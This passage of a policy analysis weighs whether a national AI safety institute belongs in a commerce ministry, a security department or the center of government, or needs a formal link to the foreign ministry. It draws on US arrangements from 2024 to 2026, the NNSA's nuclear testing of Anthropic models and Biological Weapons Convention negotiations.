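No published source clearly argues that other countries would accept tests from a standards body more readily than tests from a defense ministry. Kelly came close in Nextgov's *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024), calling for allied institutes to develop guidance that works across borders. The Federation of American Scientists says allies want American leadership on AI standards. Neither statement implies that allies would reject tests from the Pentagon.

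A science or commerce ministry's findings about another country's model are plausibly more credible in Geneva than a defense ministry's, which other delegates could say serve a military purpose. But the U.S. Department of Commerce has its own credibility problem. In June 2025 its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and of helping to ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards. A Chinese delegate could quote those duties to dismiss the center's evaluation of DeepSeek as trade policy.

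France belongs to the international network even though a security body hosts its institute, which also counts against a strong version of the claim. But including France in technical workshops is a much smaller step for other governments than accepting a French finding about a weapon in a treaty debate would be.

### The conflict of interest

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) said the British institute's researchers worked without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. The main objection to a commerce ministry is that it may bring those conflicts back. Commerce's mission is to promote economic growth, and a finding that a model helps people make weapons could delay a profitable release. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered moving the center to the Energy, Defense or State Department partly for this reason.

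Kelly rejected the idea that safety and innovation are at odds, arguing that safety makes people trust AI, trust makes them adopt it, and adoption drives innovation. This argument is convincing for the industry as a whole over several years, but less so for one company in the week before a release, when delay is certain to hurt the company and the benefit of public trust goes largely to its competitors.

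The federation's proposed laboratory would help Commerce promote exports of American AI and also help determine whether particular models need export controls. The federation presents this range as an advantage, and the same technical knowledge is useful for both jobs. But staff who had spent a year helping a company sell its model abroad would be in an uncomfortable position if they then found a reason to restrict it.

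Commerce's record doesn't establish whether the department puts industry's interests first. It blocked two of Anthropic's models, so it can act against an American company's sales, although Transformer attributes that decision largely to a struggle among people close to the president. The halt to publication might have been meant to protect industry or might have had other causes, and members of Congress were asking for an explanation in August.

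Security bodies have interests of their own. A defense ministry buys AI and may want a capability that worries a tester. An intelligence agency that learns of a weakness in a model might prefer to exploit it quietly. Lutnick voiced a related suspicion in his statement when he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Moving the center toward the White House hasn't ended the worry about industry influence. After White House officials asked the center's staff to report to them informally, critics feared that the center might alter or mute its findings to please technology companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

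## The case for a security department or the center of government

There are two arguments for moving an AI safety institute out of a science or commerce ministry. The first is for placing it in a defense, energy or intelligence body, which already has weapons specialists, secret information about threats and secure computers. The second is for placing it beside the head of government, because departments can ignore one another more easily than they can ignore a president or prime minister. France's arrangement draws on both arguments, but a placement can offer one advantage without the other. A defense ministry may understand exactly what a test result means but have no power over the commerce ministry, while a prime minister's office can give that ministry orders but has no laboratory.

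### When the right answer is secret

Every model evaluation needs someone to mark the answers. In biology, a specialist can often check an answer against published papers, but in nuclear weapons work the correct answer may be secret. US law treats information about weapon design as classified from the moment someone produces it, unless the government has released it.

A tester without a security clearance might ask a model about a difficult part of a bomb's design and get a confident answer full of figures. The tester could check the physics against a textbook, but couldn't tell whether the design would work. They might raise the alarm over a plausible but wrong answer, or pass a short one that contains the one detail a weapons program lacks. A physicist from a weapons laboratory could probably tell the two apart, but couldn't explain that judgment to the tester, because confirming that a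 figure is right would reveal the secret.

The questions can be as sensitive as the answers, since a good list shows which steps weapons experts consider hard. And if a model might produce classified information, it has to run on a computer approved for such information.

Developers have the same difficulty. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the leading AI companies, draws on workshops with nuclear security experts. It finds that companies without realistic information about threats and weaknesses struggle to design effective tests or decide what level of risk should worry them. A civilian institute would also struggle unless it had cleared staff or a cleared partner to score the test.

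### The nuclear tests of Anthropic's models

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works against their spread. In April 2024 it became Anthropic's security-cleared partner. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose what the tests found.

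After a year of testing, the partners began building a safeguard. Anthropic says the NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed sharing it with the company. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

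The partners then had to check the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' private conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

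Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, while in ordinary use almost none would be. A clean record on the relatively few harmless prompts is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier would raise false alarms in ordinary use. After Anthropic deployed it, the classifier flagged some innocent conversations about news from the Middle East, which a further check cleared. It also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running.

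Heidy Khlaaf considers the project "security theater". She has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. According to AI Now, she reasons that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets, there are none for the classifier to protect. This is a serious objection to claims that the classifier prevents a bomb, but it is less convincing as an objection to testing, because someone has to find out whether a model can work out something dangerous from public sources, and a tester without a security clearance may not recognize it.

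The NNSA example is a stronger argument for giving an institute a partner with security clearances than for placing it in a security department. The NNSA worked with Anthropic without disclosing its secrets or receiving Anthropic's user data, and neither had to join the other's organization. The US center could work the same way from inside the Commerce Department, and its agreements with developers already allow classified testing.

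A partner can also become unavailable. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson who said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company, so a dispute over military use had put the nuclear work in doubt. But the order also covered the Commerce Department, so a civilian host would not have protected the partnership.

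### Beyond nuclear weapons

The argument from classified expertise is weaker for other weapons, and even for some nuclear dangers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the main obstacle for a would-be bomb maker is getting nuclear material, not knowledge. It suggests that testers can avoid weapons secrets by studying whether AI helps people steal material or sabotage a plant. That solves only part of the problem, because the forum also says that much of the information about plant security is sensitive or classified.

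The forum says it is easier in biology and chemistry to identify knowledge that is harmful on its own. Much of that knowledge is probably in the open scientific literature, so civilian specialists can check a model's answers against it. They would still need intelligence agencies to tell them what hostile groups have tried and where those groups got stuck. The case for placing the institute in a security department is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for biological ones, although the Biological Weapons Convention is the treaty whose members currently have scientific developments on their agenda.

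### Beside the head of government

Few people have made the case for the center of government at length, and the best evidence for it comes from events in Washington in 2026. The US center had capable staff and had tested models, but no department had to act on its results. Transformer reports that the center's head, Chris Fall, was briefed on the Anthropic models that the government later blocked, and that the center seems to have tested one of them days before the model went offline. The results apparently had little effect on the decision to block them. Afterwards the White House chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary pressed Commerce, the center's own department, to work with Anthropic on restoring access, so even Commerce was responding to people closer to the president.

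An institute inside a ministry has to convince its minister, who then has to convince other ministers. In this case the Commerce Secretary seems to have had less influence than several others involved. An institute that reports to the head of government can skip those steps. Its findings can go into the decision papers, and if the defense and commerce ministries disagree about them, someone at the center can settle the disagreement. In the United States, this placement has a further advantage for weapons treaties because the National Security Council already leads interagency coordination.

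Placing an institute near the center of government does not guarantee that its advice will be heard, though. The president listened to the people who prevailed on the Anthropic models, and an office in the White House would not have given the testers the same standing. Britain's institute was still in the science department when Transformer described it as having more influence across government than its American counterpart, partly through its work with the national cybersecurity agency.

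Political leaders can also interfere more easily with an office close to them. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of the US center four days into the job. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The center was in the Commerce Department at the time, so distance had not protected it, but a move to the White House would hardly have made its head safer. The staff around a president or prime minister deal with whatever is most urgent, so they might act on a hacking threat within hours and never get to a paper for a meeting in Geneva.

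### Proposals to move the US center

No bill to move the US center to another department has advanced far. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on June 25, 2026, would write the center into law and keep it at NIST. The bill's provision for a study, which supporters of a move have cited, is weak. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the Commerce Secretary "may" study whether to transfer the center to another Commerce Department agency or make it a separate agency within the department. The Secretary could choose not to conduct the study, which would not have to consider the Energy, Defense or State departments.

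The bill would strengthen the center's ties to security agencies without moving it. The center could run classified tests, including on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its director would have to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, and could choose to consult the State Department as well. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send findings directly to the National Security Council. These provisions would give the center some of the access it would have in the White House, but not the authority.

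Money is a weaker point. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year, which its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know how much the center needed.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also wrote a much broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have the Commerce Secretary set up the center without placing it in NIST. The center would have a larger role, with $100 million a year through 2029 and the power to license the auditors that check large AI developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. This would move the center closer to regulation but keep it in the Commerce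 Department. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Most Democrats objected to how far the draft would override state AI laws, not to its plans for the center.

A bipartisan pair of senators proposed giving the work to a security department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a program in the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. A rival Senate bill, covered in Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), would instead authorize the existing center to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry.

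Some House members have privately discussed the Energy, Defense and State departments as possible hosts for the center. According to Transformer, they cite Energy's national security resources, Defense's knowledge of military uses and State's knowledge of diplomacy. Transformer also predicted in July that the center would not leave NIST soon, but that Congress might return to the idea of a separate Commerce office after the midterm elections.

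None of these proposals appears to have advanced since those elections, in which Democrats won both houses. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The plan to put the center into law has the best prospects, given the unanimous committee vote. Moving it to a security department is still mostly at the discussion stage.

### What a move could cost

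Critics of placing an institute in a security department worry first about openness. The executive order of June 2026 created a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that outsiders can't catch mistakes. Liu proposes getting a second opinion, without publishing secrets, from federally funded research centers that already have secure facilities and cleared staff. However, the centers Liu names work under Defense Department contracts, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the military. Keeping an institute in a civilian ministry doesn't ensure openness either, as the halt to the US center's publications showed.

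The same order shows the risk of a narrow focus, since its benchmark covers only hacking. An institute inside an intelligence agency might neglect pathogens, and one inside the NNSA might concentrate on nuclear questions. A law can counter this by naming the subjects to test, as the House bill does. The institute would still need specialists in each subject, and the bill would let the center hire at most 15 technical experts under special pay rules.

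The U.S. Energy Department, like a defense ministry, has its own uses for the technology it would test. The department's *AI*, an account of its national security work, says AI might drastically cut the time needed to field a new weapon system. Anthropic has introduced Claude at Lawrence Livermore, one of the department's laboratories, and hopes to expand the partnership. Officials who depend on a model for their work could be reluctant to find it unsafe. When Britain's institute announced its partnership with the defense ministry's laboratory in 2025, Khlaaf warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear systems before they were ready.

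One answer is to separate the people who test AI systems from those who use them. The NNSA official who spoke for the Anthropic tests in 2024 was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, not for building weapons. Khlaaf also wants evaluation insulated from industry partnerships, a position that also counts against the Commerce Department's voluntary agreements.

Secure computers are one of the main reasons to place an institute in a security department, but CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that linking private AI development to NNSA infrastructure gives hackers more places to attack, because sensitive data then passes through more organizations. Testing a finished model in isolation should require far fewer connections than joint research, so this risk is a better argument against linking private development to government systems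 than against testing in a secure laboratory.

A move would also bring the disruption that defenders of Britain's science department warned of, and developers might want to renegotiate their agreements. Supporters of a move can reply that these problems are temporary, while poor access to secrets or decision-makers could last for years. That reply is persuasive only if the institute can't get the access where it is. The NNSA's work with Anthropic suggests that it can get classified expertise through a partner, as long as the partner stays willing. Influence over other departments is harder to get this way, which makes the case for a move to the center of government stronger.

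## The case for a formal link to the foreign ministry, wherever the institute sits

A government could also leave its institute where it is and set up a formal link to the foreign ministry, which usually leads on weapons treaties. Moving the institute to a defense ministry or the prime minister's office would still leave it outside the foreign ministry. The choice of host hardly matters if nobody passes the institute's findings on to the diplomats.

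Contact between AI testers and treaty diplomats seems to depend heavily on events and personal acquaintances. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop on safety institutes and biosecurity held alongside an AI summit in Paris rather than a treaty meeting. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, helps run technical briefings on the Biological Weapons Convention. None of the four speakers listed in UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) came from a safety institute.

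### Who has asked for a link

The closest thing to a written proposal came from INHR, an organization with branches in the United States and Geneva. In INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), experts ask each government to name an official technical contact point on AI and biology to link the bodies responsible for national security, disease control and AI security. They also ask for a contact point between governments, which could be the same office. Organizations from China, India, Russia and the United States endorsed the text. Neither recommendation mentions foreign ministries, although a contact point for other governments would almost certainly have to work with them.

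Others have asked for parts of a channel. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants AI to be the first subject for the BWC's planned science advisory body, because models change in weeks and diplomacy takes years. In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), Nelson also proposes an exercise in which states would use AI to search public information and trade data for signs of a simulated treaty violation. An institute could help design that exercise, and its staff would get to know some diplomats through the work.

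*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the delegations to planned US-China talks on AI pair senior officials with technical experts from key agencies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls for joint research by AI researchers and arms-control specialists, mainly on military uses of AI. The House bill on the US center would leave consulting the State Department optional.

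None of these proposals specifies what an institute should send, to which office, or by what date, though a working channel would need all three.

### How each design would work

The cheapest formal link is probably a requirement that the institute write a paper before each treaty meeting. For the BWC meetings of December 2025, the institute might have delivered a draft in July. The draft would have explained what new models could do, how the testers knew, how sure they were, and which sentences a delegate could use in public. The department leading the brief would have sent back questions, other agencies would have cleared the paper, and a public version could have gone to Geneva before the November deadline. A one-page update just before the meeting would have covered any models released since.

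The July date makes sense because diplomats have little room to change course at a major conference. Participants in a Cambridge workshop warned outside experts that delegations have largely settled their positions by then (Klein, Hobson and Sundaram, 2023, *Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention*). Even an accurate paper might have no effect if it arrives in the last week.

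Several institutes could share the work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a suggestion from researchers at the Oxford Martin School that institutes worldwide write regular joint reports. These reports would help small institutes, but they could contain only what every contributor was free to disclose.

The main argument for seconding an institute scientist to the foreign ministry is that a paper can go unread. The scientist would spend a year or two in the ministry's arms-control office while the institute went on paying their salary. They would see drafts early enough to correct them, know which colleague to call with a question, and learn what diplomats can realistically get. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a wide gap between what AI safety researchers and former negotiators expect from talks with China. The ministry could also second a diplomat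 to the institute.

A scientist on the delegation can answer diplomats' questions on the spot. At the BWC Working Group's session in August 2026, members did much of their negotiating in small closed groups. Five groups were active on one day, and some delegations had only one person available, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A larger delegation could have sent an AI specialist to the group on science and technology, but that group spent the week on reporting schedules, temporary working groups and the appointment of officers. These questions suit a lawyer better than someone who tests AI systems, so for a session like that, a scientist available by phone would probably be enough.

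Accounts of the US-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 differ on how much technical expertise was present. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The Asia Society says the talks sorely lacked technical expertise and that generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council ran the American side. Both conclude that future talks need more experts. If the first account is right, though, the American experts could achieve little because China had sent none.

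A joint unit would be more permanent. It would have its own budget and take staff from the institute, the foreign ministry and perhaps a defense laboratory. They would agree in advance which kinds of result go to treaty officials. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research is a partial precedent. Parallel Parliament's *Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2024), a record of a minister's written answer, describes it as a Foreign Office-led program that several departments developed together, with initial money from a cross-government security fund. A foreign ministry can therefore lead technical work on AI without hosting the main testing body.

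A joint unit risks becoming one more office to consult. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) already assigns the prevention of biological weapons to the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, responsible innovation to the science department of the time, and international leadership to the Foreign Office. King's College London's *Britain's Biological Security Strategy* calls the government bodies involved "siloed". Placing an institute scientist in the existing arms-control center might achieve as much as a new unit, for less money.

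Moving the whole institute into the foreign ministry would give its advice the shortest path to treaty delegations, and some members of Congress have discussed the State Department as a host. The Asia Society considers State's arms-control bureau the natural place to handle the arms-control side of talks with China. But much of an institute's work, such as testing how well models can hack, has little to do with treaties, and a foreign ministry might neglect it. A place there can also be insecure. Neither the 2024 talks nor the State Department envoy's post behind them survived the change of administration.

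### Whether better evidence would change the result

All these designs rest on the assumption that better-informed delegates get better results. A skeptic can answer that the BWC's members decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others accept. Governments usually object because of their interests, which a briefing on AI won't change.

The record strongly supports this view. At the 2022 BWC review conference, Russia wanted the final document to call for an agreed solution to its allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, while the United States and Ukraine would accept only a mention of earlier proceedings. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the entire section was deleted because of the deadlock. An article reposted by Portside reports that a BWC meeting in December 2024 ended in acrimony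 after Russia prevented consensus on several measures, including science advice. Klein and colleagues describe the two usual outcomes as consensus "by deletion, or by deferral".

In the disputes of August 2026, the United States questioned language about legally binding verification and objected to letting non-members pay into a fund for international cooperation. It also wanted to delete a reference to biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin, while China wanted to keep it. None of these disputes was about what AI models can do, so an estimate of how much they help people build weapons would not have settled them. Even when AI is the subject, a single word can be an obstacle. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in a final report about AI weapons at a November 2026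 conference in Geneva on conventional weapons.

After a preparatory meeting for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Rand (2024) warned in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* that overly general discussion of AI might undermine agreement on reducing nuclear risks. Findings from an institute could make that discussion more specific.

Governments can do a good deal about biological weapons without unanimous agreement, though the skeptic is probably right about treaty text. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, covers laboratory oversight, export controls and reporting as parts of the system that keeps these weapons banned. According to SIPRI, several Western states similarly argued at a BWC meeting in 2021 that disagreement over a binding protocol should not hold up other legal and voluntary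 measures.

Test results could matter most for export controls. Suppose an institute found that a model could coach a beginner through every step of making a toxin except one that required a particular machine. By controlling exports of that machine, a government would restrict the step that AI had not made easier. It wouldn't need the consent of other BWC members, because exporting countries have insisted on keeping these decisions for themselves. The institute's formal link would therefore have to carry findings to export-licensing officials as well as to the treaty delegation.

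Any member can also submit a working paper without consensus. As the August session opened, the only paper on file came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities. The UK Government reports that it has presented its findings of Russian violations to the bodies of both the biological and chemical weapons treaties. It didn't need Russia's agreement to do so.

Science reviews are a weaker example, because the BWC's planned advisory body can't be created without consensus. In August 2026 members provisionally agreed that it would report every year, but any of them can withdraw that agreement if the whole package fails. *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that members had discussed a year earlier what "consensus" should mean in the body's reports. The Working Group's last session opens on December 7, 2026, and the group then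 has five days to finish its work.

Facts sometimes settle arguments in Geneva. In August, delegates were unsure whether an old promise to report "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years. They checked the other official languages, found that only the English was ambiguous, and agreed on new wording. This was probably easy because no government had much to lose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes a stronger claim, that shared scientific understanding was a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity. Even if that is true of AI, shared understanding would not guarantee progress.

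### Staff, postings and bargaining

Few people understand pathogens, know how to test a model and hold a security clearance, so an institute will be reluctant to lend one out. By August 2026 the BWC Working Group had spent 50 working days on substance since its creation, with ten more to come. A scientist who attended all 60 days would spend about twelve weeks in meetings over four years, for one treaty and not counting preparation. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* similarly warned that cooperation between institutes takes staff time and possibly money. Losing even one specialist would noticeably affect the US center, which has a small staff.

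Diplomats also change posts, and Klein and colleagues report that delegations lose unwritten technical knowledge when postings are short. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned members in August 2026 that the whole process risked "imploding" without an agreement. He gave the warning on his last working day in Geneva, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). CBW Events also noted that the Working Group chair's longtime assistant had left for another posting in February. If a channel depends on one diplomat who understands model evaluations, the institute will have to rebuild it every few years. This is a reason to prefer the duty to write a paper, which stays with the office when the people change.

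The fear that findings will become bargaining material is harder to address. A delegation that wants to embarrass a rival might ask the institute to hurry one result and hold back another. Other delegations would soon discount everything the institute published, and developers might hesitate to give it access to their models. The US center already has this problem. The Asia Society calls the center indispensable for talks with China but "politically awkward" as a formal counterpart, because of its ties to sometimes politicized assessments of Chinese models.

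Russia used technical-looking material this way at the 2022 BWC conference, when it showed a short film meant to prove that laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons research. The evidence included pesticide drones in a parking lot and cardboard boxes with American aid stickers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need Biological Verification and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation*, the Russian delegation then hinted that it would hold up the wider negotiations if other countries didn't show more interest. An institute's tests would be far better evidence than that film, but a hostile delegation could still dispute them. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, whereas no comparable method for AI is generally accepted.

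MacCarthy and Schonander propose protecting technical work by keeping it separate from negotiation. In their plan for US-China talks, experts would exchange testing methods and safety practices without asking for anything in return, and export controls would stay off the agenda. This separation suits a standing dialogue between two countries but is harder to apply to a treaty meeting, where the same delegates listen to the science and negotiate the text.

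A national government can still limit the pressure on its own institute. It could have the institute fix the dates and methods of its tests before anyone knows the results, and let diplomats decide whether to use a finding but not how to word it. BWC members have discussed a related safeguard, requiring experts on their advisory body to declare conflicts of interest. Some worried that the rule would be ineffective without penalties. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has served on such committees, replied that experts take the declarations seriously because they could lose future posts and funding if they made a false one.

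## United States, 2024 to 2026: how far a Commerce Department center is heard on national security

The US center has been in the Commerce Department since it began, yet its access to security officials has changed a great deal, which suggests that the host ministry is not the main influence on who listens to it. In October 2024 a presidential memorandum made the center the government's main contact with AI developers and called for it to report to the president every year. In June 2026 two new presidential directives gave the most urgent testing to other agencies, and neither named the center.

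### What the 2024 memorandum assigned

On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed the first of these documents, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It divided the testing of AI models among agencies by type of danger and by whether the tests were classified. The US AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called, would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of new models before their release, covering hacking, biological risks, chemical weapons and models that act on their own. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk.

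Classified testing went to agencies with secure facilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop rapid tests of whether a model could help with hacking. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was to seek the same ability to test models for nuclear and radiological risks. Testing for biological and chemical risks was further behind, and the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute had 210 days just to write a plan for classified tests, in consultation with the Defense Department and others.

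That plan had to include "proper safeguards" so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. The BWC bans developing biological weapons, so if a government removes a model's safeguards and tries to get pathogen designs out of it, a rival delegation could describe the test as weapons research. The State Department's treaty specialists would be the obvious people to ask how delegations in Geneva would see such a test, but the memorandum did not name State among those writing the plan. State might still have taken part as one of the "other relevant agencies".

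The memorandum also required any agency that tested a model to share its results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The institute had 180 days to test at least two unreleased models, if developers cooperated. It would pass the results to the developers, to the president's national security adviser and, "as appropriate", to other agencies. At least once a year, it would also report to the president, through the adviser, on what its tests had found and whether its methods were good enough.

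A finding about a dangerous virus would have reached the national security adviser, whose staff already coordinate the government's positions on treaties. The State Department could have heard about the finding from the adviser's staff or from the institute, but nobody had a specific duty to tell the department.

State's main task was to write, within 120 days, a strategy for promoting international norms on AI. It had to work with the Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, the US mission to the UN and the foreign aid agency. The strategy would cover allies, competitors, the UN, the G7 and technical organizations. The memorandum cited American work against the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as a precedent, but it did not assign State or any other agency to take AI test results to the weapons treaties.

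A separate group of chief AI officers included the State Department's but not the Commerce Department's. The group dealt with the government's own use of AI in security systems, so Commerce's absence is less significant than it might seem.

Most of this work came due after Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025. The memorandum set deadlines of February for State's strategy, April for the institute's first two tests and July for its first annual report. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within days. State's strategy was supposed to be consistent with that order, so part of the instruction was out of date before the strategy was due. The memorandum formally remained in force until June 2026. It is unclear how many of its tasks the agencies completed.

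### A task force that outlasted the administration

One result of the memorandum survived: the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute announced on November 20, 2024, and would chair. NIST's announcement named six bodies: the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA, and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Ten of the Energy Department's laboratories also took part. Members would jointly develop tests, assess risks and attack models to find their weaknesses. Their subjects ranged from nuclear, chemical and biological security to conventional military capabilities.

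The State Department was not a founding member, although it and Commerce were about to co-host the first meeting of the international network of institutes. The two departments could evidently work together on dealings with other countries' institutes, but weapons testing seems to have been left to agencies that could contribute laboratories or classified information.

TRAINS grew under the new administration. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST did not name them, so State may have joined. The growth suggests that security agencies found the group worth their time, but sending someone to a task force is much easier for an agency than letting the test results change a decision.

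### A new name and seventeen taskings

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center is still the government's contact point for AI developers and still leads unclassified tests, two of its main jobs from 2024. NIST's list of its duties includes a focus on "demonstrable risks" but leaves out the tests for risks to human rights and the annual report to the president that were in the 2024 memorandum.

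The center's new job of resisting foreign regulation and promoting American standards is a kind of diplomacy done from a Commerce office, but it has little to do with weapons. An official could represent the United States at standards meetings for years without meeting anyone who works on the Biological Weapons Convention.

A month later the administration published its AI Action Plan. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the plan as treating AI as a race, mainly against China, that the United States would win by leaving companies alone. The plan still gave the center seventeen taskings, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025. They cover security research, national security evaluations, global competition in AI, measurement science, coordination between agencies, and voluntary standards. Treaties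 and diplomacy are not among these subjects, though coordination between agencies could include the State Department.

The same page gives some idea of the center's work on weapons. In biology and chemistry, it planned to test how well AI systems predict and design biological molecules, and was recruiting biosecurity experts. It also planned to write reports, briefings and memos on American and foreign AI, and to run uplift studies, though these would measure how much AI helps people with ordinary work. The center claimed close partnerships with the intelligence agencies and "a premier reputation" within government. Such claims are to be expected on a recruitment page, but the number of taskings shows that the administration wanted to use the center for national security work in 2025.

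### April and May 2026: a lost director and new agreements

Accounts differ on how Collin Burns lost the job of running the center in April 2026, after four days. The Commerce Department said it chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realizing Burns had worked for Anthropic. If the Post is right, the Commerce Department did not have the final say over who ran its own center.

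Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research. He therefore brought the kind of security connections that supporters of moving the center to the Energy or Defense Department hope to gain.

The center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, and NIST reported then that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The 2024 memorandum had asked for two in the first six months. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, a software industry group called the center "the right institutional home within government" for this work.

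The center's position was already less secure than the announcement implied. The day before the announcement, news broke that the White House was considering an executive order on testing models before release. Later in May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website describing the three agreements.

A draft of the order circulated around May 20. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported that it would have let the government study new models for 90 days before release. The NSA would have run classified evaluations, and the Treasury would have organized information sharing with companies. NIST would have been one of several agencies helping to define which models the order covered. Trump put off signing the order, citing competition with China and "certain aspects" of the text.

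### The order of June 2

The version that Trump signed on June 2 shortened the 90 days to 30 at most and kept the NSA in its leading role. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, three cabinet members share responsibility for the testing arrangements. The Treasury Secretary is one. The Defense Secretary acts through the head of the NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary acts through the head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks.

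These three must consult the president's science adviser, the National Cyber Director (who acts for the White House chief of staff) and the Secretary of Commerce, "through the Director of" NIST. The order names neither the State Department nor the center. It allows coordination with other agencies "as appropriate", so the three may involve either one but don't have to.

An agency that is merely consulted is in a weak position, much like an office that State Department drafters must consult but whose clearance they don't need. Commerce's position is weaker still at the most important step, when the NSA director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department, but Commerce is not on the list. NIST may therefore help design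 the test but have no say when the NSA applies it.

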